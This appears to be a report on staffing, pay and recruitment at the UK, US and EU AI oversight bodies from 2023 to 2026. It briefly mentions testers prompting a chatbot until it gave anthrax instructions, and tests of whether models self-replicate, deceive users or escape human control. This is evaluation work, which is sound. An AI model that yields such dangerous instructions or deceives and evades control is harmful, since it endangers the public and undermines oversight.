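# Staffing of the UK, US and EU AI oversight bodies, 2023 to 2026

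## The three bodies and how their staff are counted

The United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union each run a public body that examines the most capable AI models, such as those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The British and American bodies began in 2023 and the European one in 2024. Each has had to recruit researchers whom these companies also want to hire, while following its own government's rules on pay, recruitment and budgets. Their published staff figures are not directly comparable because the bodies do different work and the figures cover different groups of people.

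### What the bodies do

The UK AI Security Institute (the UK institute) tests leading AI models before and after companies release them. Its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, started work in 2023. That November, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute at a summit at Bletchley Park, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June 2026 the UK institute described itself on its website as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its parent department may have changed since then, because by November 2026 the House of Commons had a committee to scrutinise a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

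A New York Times article of May 2026, which The Indian Express republished, describes an example of the institute's daily work in which four of its experts sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced instructions for making anthrax. The institute reports such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness. It also publishes testing software, funds outside researchers and briefs other parts of government.

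A large testing staff is of limited use to the UK institute when companies do not share their models, and the institute has no legal power to make them do so. It relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, and it neither approves nor bans models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was over (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*), although ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. Testing of the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resumed in October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

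The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it within NIST, as MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had signed an order in September telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a change that ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* describes. Anyone looking for the centre's staff figures has to search under all three names.

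The US centre's tasks overlap with those of the UK institute but focus more on industry and national security. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, assessments of foreign systems, and work abroad to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had just signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

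The US centre has no legal power over developers either. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI security told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners saw them. The framework does not authorise compulsory licences or permits, according to a clause that Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) quotes in full. The centre also had no statute of its own in June 2026, when a House panel advanced a bill to establish it in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

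The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has kept the same name throughout. It is the only one of the three bodies with legal powers over companies. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which are models that can do many tasks. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, the Act gives the Commission power to evaluate these models, request information and corrective measures from the companies that provide them, and apply sanctions. The AI Office also promotes the use of AI in European industry, health care and science, and only one of its six units, the AI Safety unit, oversees the most capable models.

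Two bodies with a hundred staff each may differ greatly in their capacity to test models, because legal powers change the kind of staff a body needs. A regulator that means to penalise a company must be able to defend the decision in court, so it needs lawyers and investigators as well as people who can test a model. A research institute can spend a larger share of its budget on engineers.

The law in Britain and America may change. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory access to models as one of ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from the UK institute, to hold the access powers, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The government had already tabled its own clause in October. In *Britain is quietly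 seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets the clause as one that would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their products.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals in Washington in early December, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department able to block dangerous models. It adds that one of the bills, which would require federal approval before a release, would in effect formalise what the administration already does, so practice may be stricter than the June order suggests. A further bill would put the National Security Agency in charge of compulsory reviews (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). A separate regulator or the National Security Agency would need its own testers, and might well try to recruit them from the existing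 bodies.

### From a promise to a working employee

When a government announces a bigger AI body, it is usually announcing more money. On 24 October 2026, four days before its budget update, the British government said it would invest a further £120 million in the UK institute, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The announcement did not itself add any staff. In the United States, Congress must authorise spending in one law and appropriate the money in another. The House bill on the US centre dealt with authorisation, so the centre would still need an appropriation if the bill passed.

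Managers then have to use the money to create posts. A post is an approved and funded job, whether or not anyone fills it. Only part of a budget pays for posts. The UK institute also funds research grants, for example, so dividing the £120 million by a typical salary would greatly overstate the number of recruits.

Next the body advertises the job and selects a candidate. Public employers generally have to recruit openly and by set criteria, with written applications, shortlisting and one or more interviews. A strong candidate may take another offer in the meantime. The AI Office also collects the names of potential applicants through an expression-of-interest form on its website, but a large number of completed forms is evidence only of interest.

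Many successful candidates must then pass security clearance, a background check required for access to secret or sensitive material. An AI testing body cannot easily skip this step. The UK institute works with national security agencies, and the US centre's agreements with developers provide for testing in classified settings. Clearance can take months, and the candidate may also have to serve out a notice period or move to another country. Recruits add to the working staff only once they start the job, and they then need time to become useful.

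A published "staff" figure can come from almost any point in this sequence. A minister may give the number of posts a budget will fund. A press office may add people who have accepted an offer but are still waiting for clearance. Other figures include contractors, visiting researchers or staff on loan. Recruitment totals leave out departures, so a body that reports 30 hires in a year has grown by only ten if 20 people left.

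### The measures

Headcount is the number of people working for a body on a given date, whatever their hours. Full-time equivalent adds up their working time, so two half-time workers count as one. Technical staff are the researchers and engineers, not people in policy, legal and administrative jobs. In practice the distinction is unclear, and a body may or may not class a biologist who designs tests, or a manager who used to write code, as technical.

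A secondment is a temporary loan of an employee from one organisation to another, often with the lender still paying the salary. A seconded employee can therefore be counted twice. In May 2026 Britain and Australia signed an agreement that could lead to staff exchanges between their two AI institutes, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. If a British researcher spent a year in Canberra on such an exchange, both institutes could legitimately include her in their totals.

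The same difficulty arises inside a single government. In October 2026 the Trump administration was planning to move three senior officials of the US centre to the White House, as CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported. In November the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited two former officials who said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If such people stay on NIST's payroll, the centre's headcount stays the same even though it loses some or all of their time.

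The measures can give very different figures for the same unit. Suppose a unit has 20 posts. Ten full-time and four half-time employees fill 14 of them, and eight of these employees are researchers or engineers. Two more people have accepted offers and are awaiting clearance, and the other four posts are vacant. A university has also lent the unit three researchers, who occupy none of its posts.

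| What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Technical staff on the payroll | 8 |
| Full-time equivalent, payroll only | 12 |
| Headcount, payroll only | 14 |
| Headcount with the three secondees | 17 |
| Headcount with secondees and accepted offers | 19 |
| Posts | 20 |

Any number in that table is a defensible count of the unit's staff. Someone who read "8" one year and "20" the next would conclude that the unit had more than doubled, though it might not have hired anybody.

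### Two figures for one institute

In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the UK institute had "roughly 100 employees", drawn from intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies. In June the institute claimed on its website to have more than 100 technical staff, and listed its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. If the website is right, the institute's total staff exceeds 100 by at least the size of those other teams. The newspaper may have mistaken the technical figure for the total, or rounded loosely. Neither source specifies whether its figure includes secondees or part-time workers, so the two cannot be reconciled exactly. The institute's figure is better for counting researchers and engineers because it specifies which staff it covers, though the institute also uses it to attract recruits.

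Treating a partial count as a full headcount would distort comparisons over time. If "roughly 100 employees" is read as the UK institute's total for May 2026 and compared with a later, complete headcount, the institute will seem to have expanded rapidly, but part of the apparent growth would be administrators and policy advisers who were already there. Comparisons with the AI Office have a similar problem. In May 2026 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but that figure includes lawyers, economists and administrative assistants across all six units, so it doesn't show which body had more people able to test a model.

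The UK institute's yearly funding is about nine times the US centre's. The institute put its funding at £66 million per financial year, or about $88 million at the exchange rate used in the New York Times article, which reported that the US centre would receive roughly $10 million in 2026. The Associated Press similarly put the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. The New York Times article compared the $10 million with £360 million (about $480 million) of government backing for the UK institute, a ratio of 48 to one, but £360 million is about five and a half years of funding at the institute's yearly figure and presumably covers several years.

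This report counts people as staff only once there is evidence that they have arrived. It treats promised funding, authorised posts and recruitment targets as plans. Where a body reports "more than 125 staff", that means at least 126, with no upper limit, so a body that gives the same figure a year later may have stayed the same size or grown considerably. Growth rates calculated from such figures are rough estimates at best.

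## April 2023 to December 2024: the UK recruits its first research team

The UK institute began as a taskforce that Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. In May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and each agreed to let British officials test new models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). At the time, the government had almost nobody who could do this testing.

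Only part of the £100 million was for research. The taskforce also had to find uses for AI in public services and strengthen Britain's AI capabilities, and its parent department kept those jobs when the taskforce became the institute in November 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper that Donelan presented to Parliament at the launch, promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. That promise probably helped recruitment, because a researcher with a good job at an AI company has little reason to join a taskforce that may close in a year.

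### The lone researcher of June 2023

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June 2023. In the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), published that September, he wrote that when he started, the department's roughly 1,500 civil servants included one frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience in the field. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his PhD to join in April.

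Hogarth is the source of every published version of this claim, and his wording has changed. In October 2023 he specified that he meant full-time employees. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) he dropped the word "frontier", which implies that the department had only one AI researcher of any kind. He also described Rajkumar there as Donelan's AI policy adviser.

The original version is believable, since Hogarth named the person and the department published the claim about itself. The broader version is harder to accept. Sarah Munby, the department's most senior official, told MPs in December 2023 that around 120 people worked in its dedicated AI teams, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). That was six months after Hogarth arrived, and most of the 120 were presumably policy staff, but some may well have had research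 training. Hogarth's count also leaves out the rest of government, including a data science team at 10 Downing Street that helped the taskforce with computing power. However, his count may be too high if Rajkumar spent his time advising a minister, because the department may then have had nobody testing models.

### From one to more than thirty

At first Hogarth measured progress by his researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI, and did not publish their number. The table combines the figures in his four progress reports with those in a post by the institute's leaders for its first anniversary.

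| Date | Technical researchers | Combined experience | Partner organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years | no figure |
| 7 September 2023 | no figure | over 50 years | 4 |
| 30 October 2023 | no figure | 150 years | 11 |
| 5 February 2024 | 23 | 168 years | over 20 |
| 20 May 2024 | over 30 | no figure | no figure |
| 13 November 2024 | no figure | no figure | no figure |

Total years of experience are a poor measure of headcount, because one professor with 15 years in the field adds as much to the total as five recruits with three years each. The third report, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), was the first to give both figures, which work out at about seven years per researcher. If the average was similar in 2023, the team had about seven researchers in early September and about 20 by the end of October.

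On that rough estimate, most of the first 23 researchers joined before the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Growth then slowed sharply, with combined experience rising by only 18 years between November and January. A team of 20 would gain about five of those years just by staying for three months.

The figure of 23 almost certainly covers the whole technical team, although a summary on the AI Security Institute's website describes them as 23 "new" researchers since October. If all 23 were new, the team's combined experience would hardly have grown by only 18 years, unless several veterans had left at the same time.

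On 20 May 2024, Hogarth published the fourth progress report, which stated that the institute had "over 30" technical staff. The same sentence still headed the institute's organisational news page when the latest item there was from February 2026. A few months later, the institute claimed more than 100 technical staff elsewhere on its site. Anyone who took the old figure as current would have thought the institute had barely grown in almost two years.

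### Where the recruits came from

Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report (2023) that the hardest part of building the taskforce was persuading leading researchers to join. The government could not match AI companies' pay, and researchers also valued those companies' prestige and the chance to learn there. He offered them a mission instead, as part of the first team in any G7 government able to evaluate the risks of the newest models.

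Hogarth, the chair, took no salary and reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, which gave a very small unit unusual weight in Whitehall. When the taskforce needed a director to run the civil service side, Sunak released Ollie Ilott, who had led his domestic private office and had a reputation for building good teams. Ilott was still director in November 2024, and Hogarth was still chair in 2026. Matt Clifford, another investor, represented the prime minister only for the Bletchley Park summit. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November 2023 that his last day was that Friday.

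Personal networks brought in some of the best-known technical staff. The taskforce advertised jobs and collected expressions of interest through an online form, and well-connected supporters also encouraged people to apply. On a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, Hogarth learned that AI researchers he had not known about were urging their contacts to join, and that others had lobbied company leaders on the taskforce's behalf. Jade Leung took a big pay cut when she left OpenAI for the taskforce in October 2023 (Perrigo, 2024, *Jade Leung*). She became the institute's chief technology officer.

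Geoffrey Irving, who led a safety team at Google DeepMind, was harder to recruit. In July 2023 a potential recruit had told Hogarth that the taskforce might hire some good people but perhaps never anyone like Irving. Hogarth announced Irving as a research director on 5 February 2024. Irving had left DeepMind in December but chose to take time off, as he recalls in *Reflections on AISI*, and did not start until April, about two months after the announcement. He stayed for about two years.

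The UK recruited research leaders from universities quickly because academics did not always have to give up their posts. Yarin Gal became research director in September 2023 while remaining an associate professor at Oxford, and he was still research director in May 2024. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped plan the research programme before the summit and left after six months. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, joined in February 2024 to lead work on AI's effects on society. Academics who keep a university job may work only a day or two a week for the institute, but Hogarth's reports do not give anyone's hours.

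Rumman Chowdhury's time as a research director was even shorter. She ran Humane Intelligence, an organisation that tests AI systems for social harms, and Hogarth welcomed her to the taskforce on 30 October 2023. Just over three months later, he wrote that they had agreed to find other ways of working together, partly so that she could focus on her other projects. He had named four senior figures as joining the research side in 2023 (Gal, Krueger, Leung and Chowdhury), and two had left by early February 2024. These short stays may have been worthwhile, since Krueger helped when the taskforce had hardly anyone else, but the institute had to replace its early leaders while trying to grow.

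Secondments played a smaller part, at least among the people Hogarth named. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, who founded the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, joined on secondment in 2023 to design tests of how models affect society. None of the four progress reports gives an end date for their secondments. By November, several companies and civil society groups had expressed interest in lending staff, and the department was working on arrangements with AI developers. Engineers on loan from developers know how companies build current models, but having them test their employer's products or a rival's carries an obvious risk. Agreements with the US institute in April 2024 and the Canadian institute in May also provided for staff exchanges, though this does not show that anyone moved.

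Much of the taskforce's early testing expertise came from people it never employed. ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic systems for the ability to copy themselves and adapt without human help, worked with the taskforce before the summit. Trail of Bits, a security company, studied the risks of AI in hacking. Heidy Khlaaf, who led that project, had run the safety evaluation of OpenAI's programming model Codex. Apollo Research joined in October to study whether models might deceive their users or escape human control.

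The taskforce worked with these partners to prepare a research programme for the summit, where its staff gave ten-minute demonstrations of misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Perhaps 20 researchers, many of them only weeks into the job, would have struggled to do this alone. The partnerships continued after the summit, and by February 2024 more than 20 partners, including the biology research group FutureHouse, were helping the institute build its standard sets of tests. The technical headcount for this period therefore leaves out an unpublished number of people who were working on British tests.

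### The 2024 target and the San Francisco office

The taskforce's earliest staffing target came in September 2023, when Hogarth planned to expand the research team "by another order of magnitude", or about tenfold. He gave no deadline or starting headcount. If he meant the team's combined years of experience, the measure he was using at the time, the target was about 500 years, and the team had 168 in January 2024. If he meant people, and the team had about seven researchers when he set the target, he was aiming for around 70, which the institute had probably not reached by May 2024.

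In February 2024 Hogarth replaced this with a target that outsiders could check, a team of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. It is unclear whether the institute met it. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, reported in November that the institute had evaluated 16 models, but gave no staff number. Earlier growth suggests a near miss. The team grew from 23 to at least 31 in the 15 weeks between the February and May reports, and at that pace it would have reached about 48 by the end of December. This is only an extrapolation from a minimum figure, and a few more hires would have brought the team to 50.

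The general election of July 2024 may have slowed the institute's recruitment. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a separate unit in the same department, had 43 full-time equivalent staff in September 2024 against an agreed 70, according to a written answer by the junior minister Clark (2024), in *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*. In October Clark explained that the incubator had paused recruitment for the pre-election period and would resume shortly. Her answers do not cover the institute, which may have been allowed to carry on hiring.

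The institute also tried to widen its pool of candidates by opening an office in San Francisco, where researchers could work for the British government without moving to Britain. Donelan announced on 20 May 2024 that the office, the institute's first overseas, would open that summer. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute to set up in San Francisco* reported that a research director would lead the office and recruit a technical team, alongside the 30 or more technical staff in London. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing our San Francisco office* gave three reasons for the move, which were to hire more top talent, work closely with the US institute and be nearer to the wider research community.

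It is uncertain how far the San Francisco office got in 2024. In May the institute was advertising research jobs in London but had not yet advertised those in San Francisco. Six months after the office was announced, Ilott and Leung did not mention it in their account of the first year.

On 28 May 2024 the Commons science committee praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team and urged the next government to let the institute recruit the staff it needed, according to Research Professional News. But the committee also expressed "major concern" that the institute could not get access to developers' future systems.

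Access to models affected recruitment as well as testing, because Hogarth had promised researchers the same resources for safety work that they would find at a leading company. The companies' commitment to provide access turned out to be loose. TIME reports that British officials first asked for the models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, but the companies refused to hand over their most valuable property. The government settled for testing through a chat interface, and the companies agreed not to log the tests. Researchers who needed to examine a model's weights still had a good reason to stay at the company that made it.

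### A startup under Treasury rules

Hogarth called the taskforce "a start-up inside government", and the institute has kept using the phrase. It fits in some respects. An outside investor chaired the organisation, it recruited from companies, and Hogarth modelled his progress reports on the updates that startups send to their investors. The team also grew from one researcher to 23 in about eight months, which is fast for a government team built from scratch.

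The first progress report closes with the statement that the taskforce "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". In law it was part of the department. Munby was answerable for its spending as accounting officer, and the Treasury's usual spending controls applied. Everyone it appointed had to comply with the department's policy on conflicts of interest. When they left, they came under the business appointment rules, which can restrict the jobs that former officials take. Those rules matter to a researcher who plans to serve for a year or two and then return to an AI company.

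Conflicts of interest were a particular problem because the field was small. Donelan told the Commons committee in December 2023 that, on some accounts, everyone who truly understood frontier AI would fit into one train carriage. Nearly all of them had worked for the frontier AI companies, advised them or owned shares in them. Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The sale cost him a lot of money, since the company's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion by May 2026, according to the New York Times article in The Indian Express.

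Munby said that she had gone through Hogarth's portfolio with him line by line, and that he would sell every holding related to the taskforce's work at its value on the day of his appointment. The department also set up a dedicated team to examine the interests of taskforce recruits so that they could start quickly without any change to the rule. A unit without the prime minister's backing might have had to wait for the department's ordinary checks.

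The process was hard for outsiders to judge. Committee member Rebecca Long Bailey asked whether the department would publish evidence of the sales, and Munby said only that it might give more details once the sales were complete. When Long Bailey objected that the public would have to take the department's word for it, Munby replied that the government usually handled conflicts of interest this way.

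Hogarth acknowledged trouble with the civil service but gave few details, leaving readers in May 2024 "to speculate on the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome". Irving writes that friction with government rules has in many ways decreased during his time at the institute, because people in government tend to allow more freedom to a team that produces results. If so, the institute had less freedom in its first year, when it was trying to hire fastest, than it did later.

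## How the UK institute pays above the civil service scale

The UK institute pays its technical staff a civil service base salary plus a technical allowance that can double it. The allowance lets the institute offer more to researchers and engineers, who are hard to recruit, without raising pay across its department. In August 2026, most of its offers to technical staff were between £65,000 and £145,000 a year.

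### Base salary and allowance

The institute first places a recruit on one of its own levels, from 3 to 7, based on the scope of the job and the recruit's experience. Each level has a single base salary. The adverts do not match the levels to civil service grades, but the salaries are close to ordinary pay for the four grades below the Senior Civil Service, which in ascending order are higher executive officer, senior executive officer, Grade 7 and Grade 6. Level 5 seems to correspond to Grade 7, and Levels 6 and 7, which share a base salary, to Grade 6.

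The institute then adds the allowance to bring total pay up to the range for that level. According to the institute's *Careers* page, the allowance is part of normal pay, and staff can spend it however they like. The table gives the rates from the institute's job advert *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, which closed on 30 August 2026.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total | Allowance as share of base |
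|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | 63–88% |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | 79–101% |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | 70–87% |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | 68–81% |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | 94% |

Total pay at each level has barely changed since 2024. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024) offered £65,000 to £135,000 for Levels 3 to 6 in June 2024, and those levels still paid the same in August 2026. An April 2025 advert, reposted by the jobs site Jobijoba, lists Level 7 at £145,000.

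Base salaries rose between 2024 and 2026, by 12% at Level 3 and 8% at Level 6, and the institute cut the allowance by the same amount in pounds. Someone starting at the bottom of Level 3 was offered an allowance of £29,280 in 2024 and £25,150 in 2026, for the same total of £65,000. Much of the change came late, as an AISI advert for research scientists that was live in April 2026 still listed a Level 5 base of £55,805, almost £6,000 less than in August. Prices rose over the same period, so the institute's offer to new recruits has lost value. Existing staff may have done better if they kept their full allowance when their base salary rose, but the adverts do not show whether they did.

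### A Level 5 salary, worked through

A technical programme manager hired by the institute at the bottom of Level 5 would receive a base salary of £61,620 and an allowance of £43,380, for a total of £105,000. The allowance adds 70% to base pay.

The employer's pension contribution is 28.97% of the base salary only, or about £17,850 a year. If the allowance counted too, the contribution would be about £30,420, roughly £12,570 more. The civil service scheme is a defined benefit scheme, so the pension depends on pensionable pay and length of service, and this employee would build up a pension like that of a colleague earning £61,620.

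The allowance raises salary by 70%, but it raises the combined value of salary and employer pension contributions by only 55%, from about £79,470 a year to about £122,850. A researcher in her twenties who plans to stay for two years may not mind. The arrangement is less attractive to someone who wants a career in government, because moving from the top of Level 6 to Level 7 adds £10,000 in pay but nothing to the employer's pension contribution.

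The institute has calculated pensions this way since at least 2024. An AI Safety Institute advert for a senior research scientist, which closed that August, listed an employer's contribution of £14,771 on a £105,000 salary, which is 27% of the £54,710 base. The later rise in base pay has helped new recruits a little, because more of the same total now counts towards their pension.

### Who has to approve it

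Under HM Treasury's *Guidance for the approval of senior pay* (2025), the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, a minister, must approve any new central government appointment with total pay above £174,000. Allowances count towards that figure, so a department cannot avoid the check by keeping the base salary low. The Chief Secretary has delegated some of these approvals for Senior Civil Service posts to the civil service's chief operating officer.

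The salaries at all five of the institute's levels are below the threshold. An earlier edition of HM Treasury's *Guidance for approval of senior pay* set the threshold at £150,000, and the institute may have set its top level at £145,000 to stay under it. The threshold has since risen, and in August 2026 the institute could have added almost £29,000 to its top salary without reaching it, but the advertised maximum was still £145,000.

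Staying below the threshold also saves time, because the Treasury tells departments to allow at least three weeks for a decision. In the AI industry, candidates normally start work about one week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

The adverts do not name who approves the allowance itself. Approval probably requires agreement from outside the institute. In July 2026 AISI was advertising for a pay and reward lead, whose duties included helping with "complex pay proposals" and dealing with senior people in the department and across government.

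The institute could in principle get around these limits by taking an engineer on secondment at company pay. When a private employer lends someone to a public body, the Treasury counts only what the body reimburses. In an example from the Treasury's guidance, the employee earns £250,000 but the public body reimburses the employer only £100,000, so the secondment needs no ministerial approval.

### Compared with other civil servants

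Other departments also pay technologists extra, but much less. The jobs site that carried the June 2024 advert listed a Grade 7 technical architect post at the Ministry of Defence with a salary of £57,670 and an allowance of up to £15,300, for a maximum of £72,970. The institute was offering senior research scientists at least £105,000 in total, on a slightly lower base salary. At Grade 6, the Department for Work and Pensions offered a lead engineer up to £89,995.

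The closest comparison is with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which also needs AI engineers. It advertised a Grade 6 post at £67,126 to £103,924, and the top of that range is £31,000 below the top of the institute's Level 6. The institute tells applicants that its technical roles are not covered by the government's common pay framework for digital, data and technology staff because they require deep expertise in frontier AI.

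Policy, operations and other non-technical staff at the institute get ordinary civil service pay. The pay and reward lead, a senior executive officer, would earn £44,620. A technical recruit at Level 4 has a base salary £2,735 higher but would earn about twice as much in total before tax. In August 2026 the institute offered its head of finance and business services £69,675 to £82,860, which is below the £85,000 minimum for Level 4.

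The institute pays the allowance for technical jobs, including some that don't require a machine learning researcher. One is the technical programme manager in the worked example, who plans projects with researchers, tests their reasoning and keeps the work moving. A policy adviser's job counts as non-technical and gets no allowance, even if the adviser needs to understand the same research.

### What the extra pay has achieved

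The institute has hired more than 100 technical staff while paying the allowance, and this would surely have been harder if it had offered experienced researchers only £61,620. But the public evidence does not include job acceptance or resignation rates with and without the allowance, so it is impossible to tell how many people the extra money brought in or kept.

The institute also changed how it recruited. The law lets the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, make exceptions to the usual rule of open competition. In 2024 the institute asked the Commission for help because the usual process was too slow for candidates whom several employers wanted. The Commission granted "class approvals", letting the institute hire a small number of people for certain types of role outside open competition. Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews. The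 Commission monitored the appointments, later allowed more of them, and has since extended the approach to other organisations.

Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, said this hiring process enabled it "to compete successfully" for specialists in demand worldwide. Her comment appeared in an article by the regulator that had designed the process with her, so it is likely to be somewhat generous. Still, faster hiring and higher pay probably reinforced each other, since candidates may turn down even a good offer if they have already accepted a rival's.

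Some of the best-known recruits took the job despite the pay. Leung told Perrigo that her move from OpenAI was worth the pay cut because a body representing the public should decide how to govern AI. Geoffrey Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he thought progress on safety was too slow and that he could have more influence in government than on a company's safety team. He also felt uneasy at the companies because safety work there can speed up AI development. He did not mention pay in that account or in *Reflections on AISI*, where he gave family reasons for leaving in 2026.

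These accounts are weak evidence about the allowance. Leung and Irving were senior and had already worked at leading AI companies, so they could probably afford a pay cut more easily than a junior engineer paying London rent. Candidates who turned the institute down over money have not published their accounts. My guess is that the allowance matters most at Levels 3 and 4, where it turns a modest London salary into a comfortable one, but there are no public figures to check this against.

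### Objections to the allowance

The allowance creates a large pay gap between colleagues who may sit in the same meetings and have similar base salaries. Under the Treasury's principles for senior pay, employers should keep pay consistent across grades "to ensure fairness" and consider the effect on the rest of the public sector. But they should also keep pace in digital and technology work and reward people who excel, so the principles can be used to argue for or against the allowance.

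The institute says it pays more because it needs skills the government does not have. Its department told the Civil Service Commission that it could not find the specialised AI expertise it needed elsewhere in government. That is a good reason to pay machine learning researchers more, but a weaker reason to pay programme managers more, since the government already employs many of them.

Pensions narrow the gap somewhat. If the head of finance receives the same 28.97% contribution on the whole salary, pay and contributions total about £106,860 a year at the top of the job's range. A technical recruit at the bottom of Level 4 gets about £98,720. The comparison is still awkward for the institute, because the recruit may be only a few years into a career.

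Staff also have reason to ask how long the allowance will last. Withdrawing it would cut the Level 5 employee's pay by 41%, from £105,000 to £61,620. The two 2024 adverts offered temporary terms of 12 to 24 months, so the institute could regularly reconsider what it paid. The institute now assures applicants that the allowance is part of their total salary, but that is not a promise to renew it. The rules may still have been unsettled in July 2026, since one measure of success for the new pay and reward lead was "improved clarity and momentum" on the technical allowance and senior pay.

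The obvious objection to the allowance is that it is too small. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times article carried by The Indian Express, reports that many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. The institute's £145,000 maximum, which does not apply to its senior leaders, was worth about $195,000 at the time, or about a tenth of a $2 million package.

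Ellie O'Shea of the recruitment firm Trident Search told the technology news site The Stack that strict civil service pay bands compare badly with what large companies offer. She did not think pay would necessarily determine whether technical people joined, but warned that some might stay away for fear of missing the latest technology. The institute can address that fear better than most public employers because it offers staff plenty of computing power and access to new models before their release.

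Some staff described their time at the institute to the New York Times as a "tour of duty". For people who see it that way, the low pay is temporary, and the allowance only has to make it bearable for a year or two. The allowance helps to recruit people but does less to keep them, because an experienced tester gives up more company pay with every year she stays. The institute seems to recognise the problem. In its advert for the pay and reward lead, it described pay and retention as top priorities for its director and chief technology officer.

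## November 2023 to January 2025: the US institute starts on $10 million a year

The Biden administration announced the US institute in November 2023 at the Bletchley Park summit, where the UK institute also began. Congress gave the US institute up to $10 million for each of its first two fiscal years, which run from October to September. The UK institute had about £50 million ($65 million) a year, according to Gregory Allen, who interviewed the US institute's director in July 2024 for CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). No public count of the US institute's staff exists for this period, but its budget sets a rough upper limit.

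### Seven leaders and no headcount

The institute had barely been set up in its first few months. President Biden wanted it to help the Commerce Department carry out its share of his executive order on AI. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named the first two leaders on 7 February 2024, according to Husch Blackwell's *NIST Introduces the Leaders of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). In her announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, the U.S. Department of Commerce still wrote that the institute "will be established" at NIST. Raimondo named five more leaders on 16 April, as Cooper reported in *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders* (2024).

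| Leader | Role | Came from |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | White House National Economic Council |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | NIST |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | Alignment Research Center, a non-profit |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | University of Southern California |
| Mara Quintero Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Economic Development Administration, part of Commerce |
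| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Stanford University |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy |

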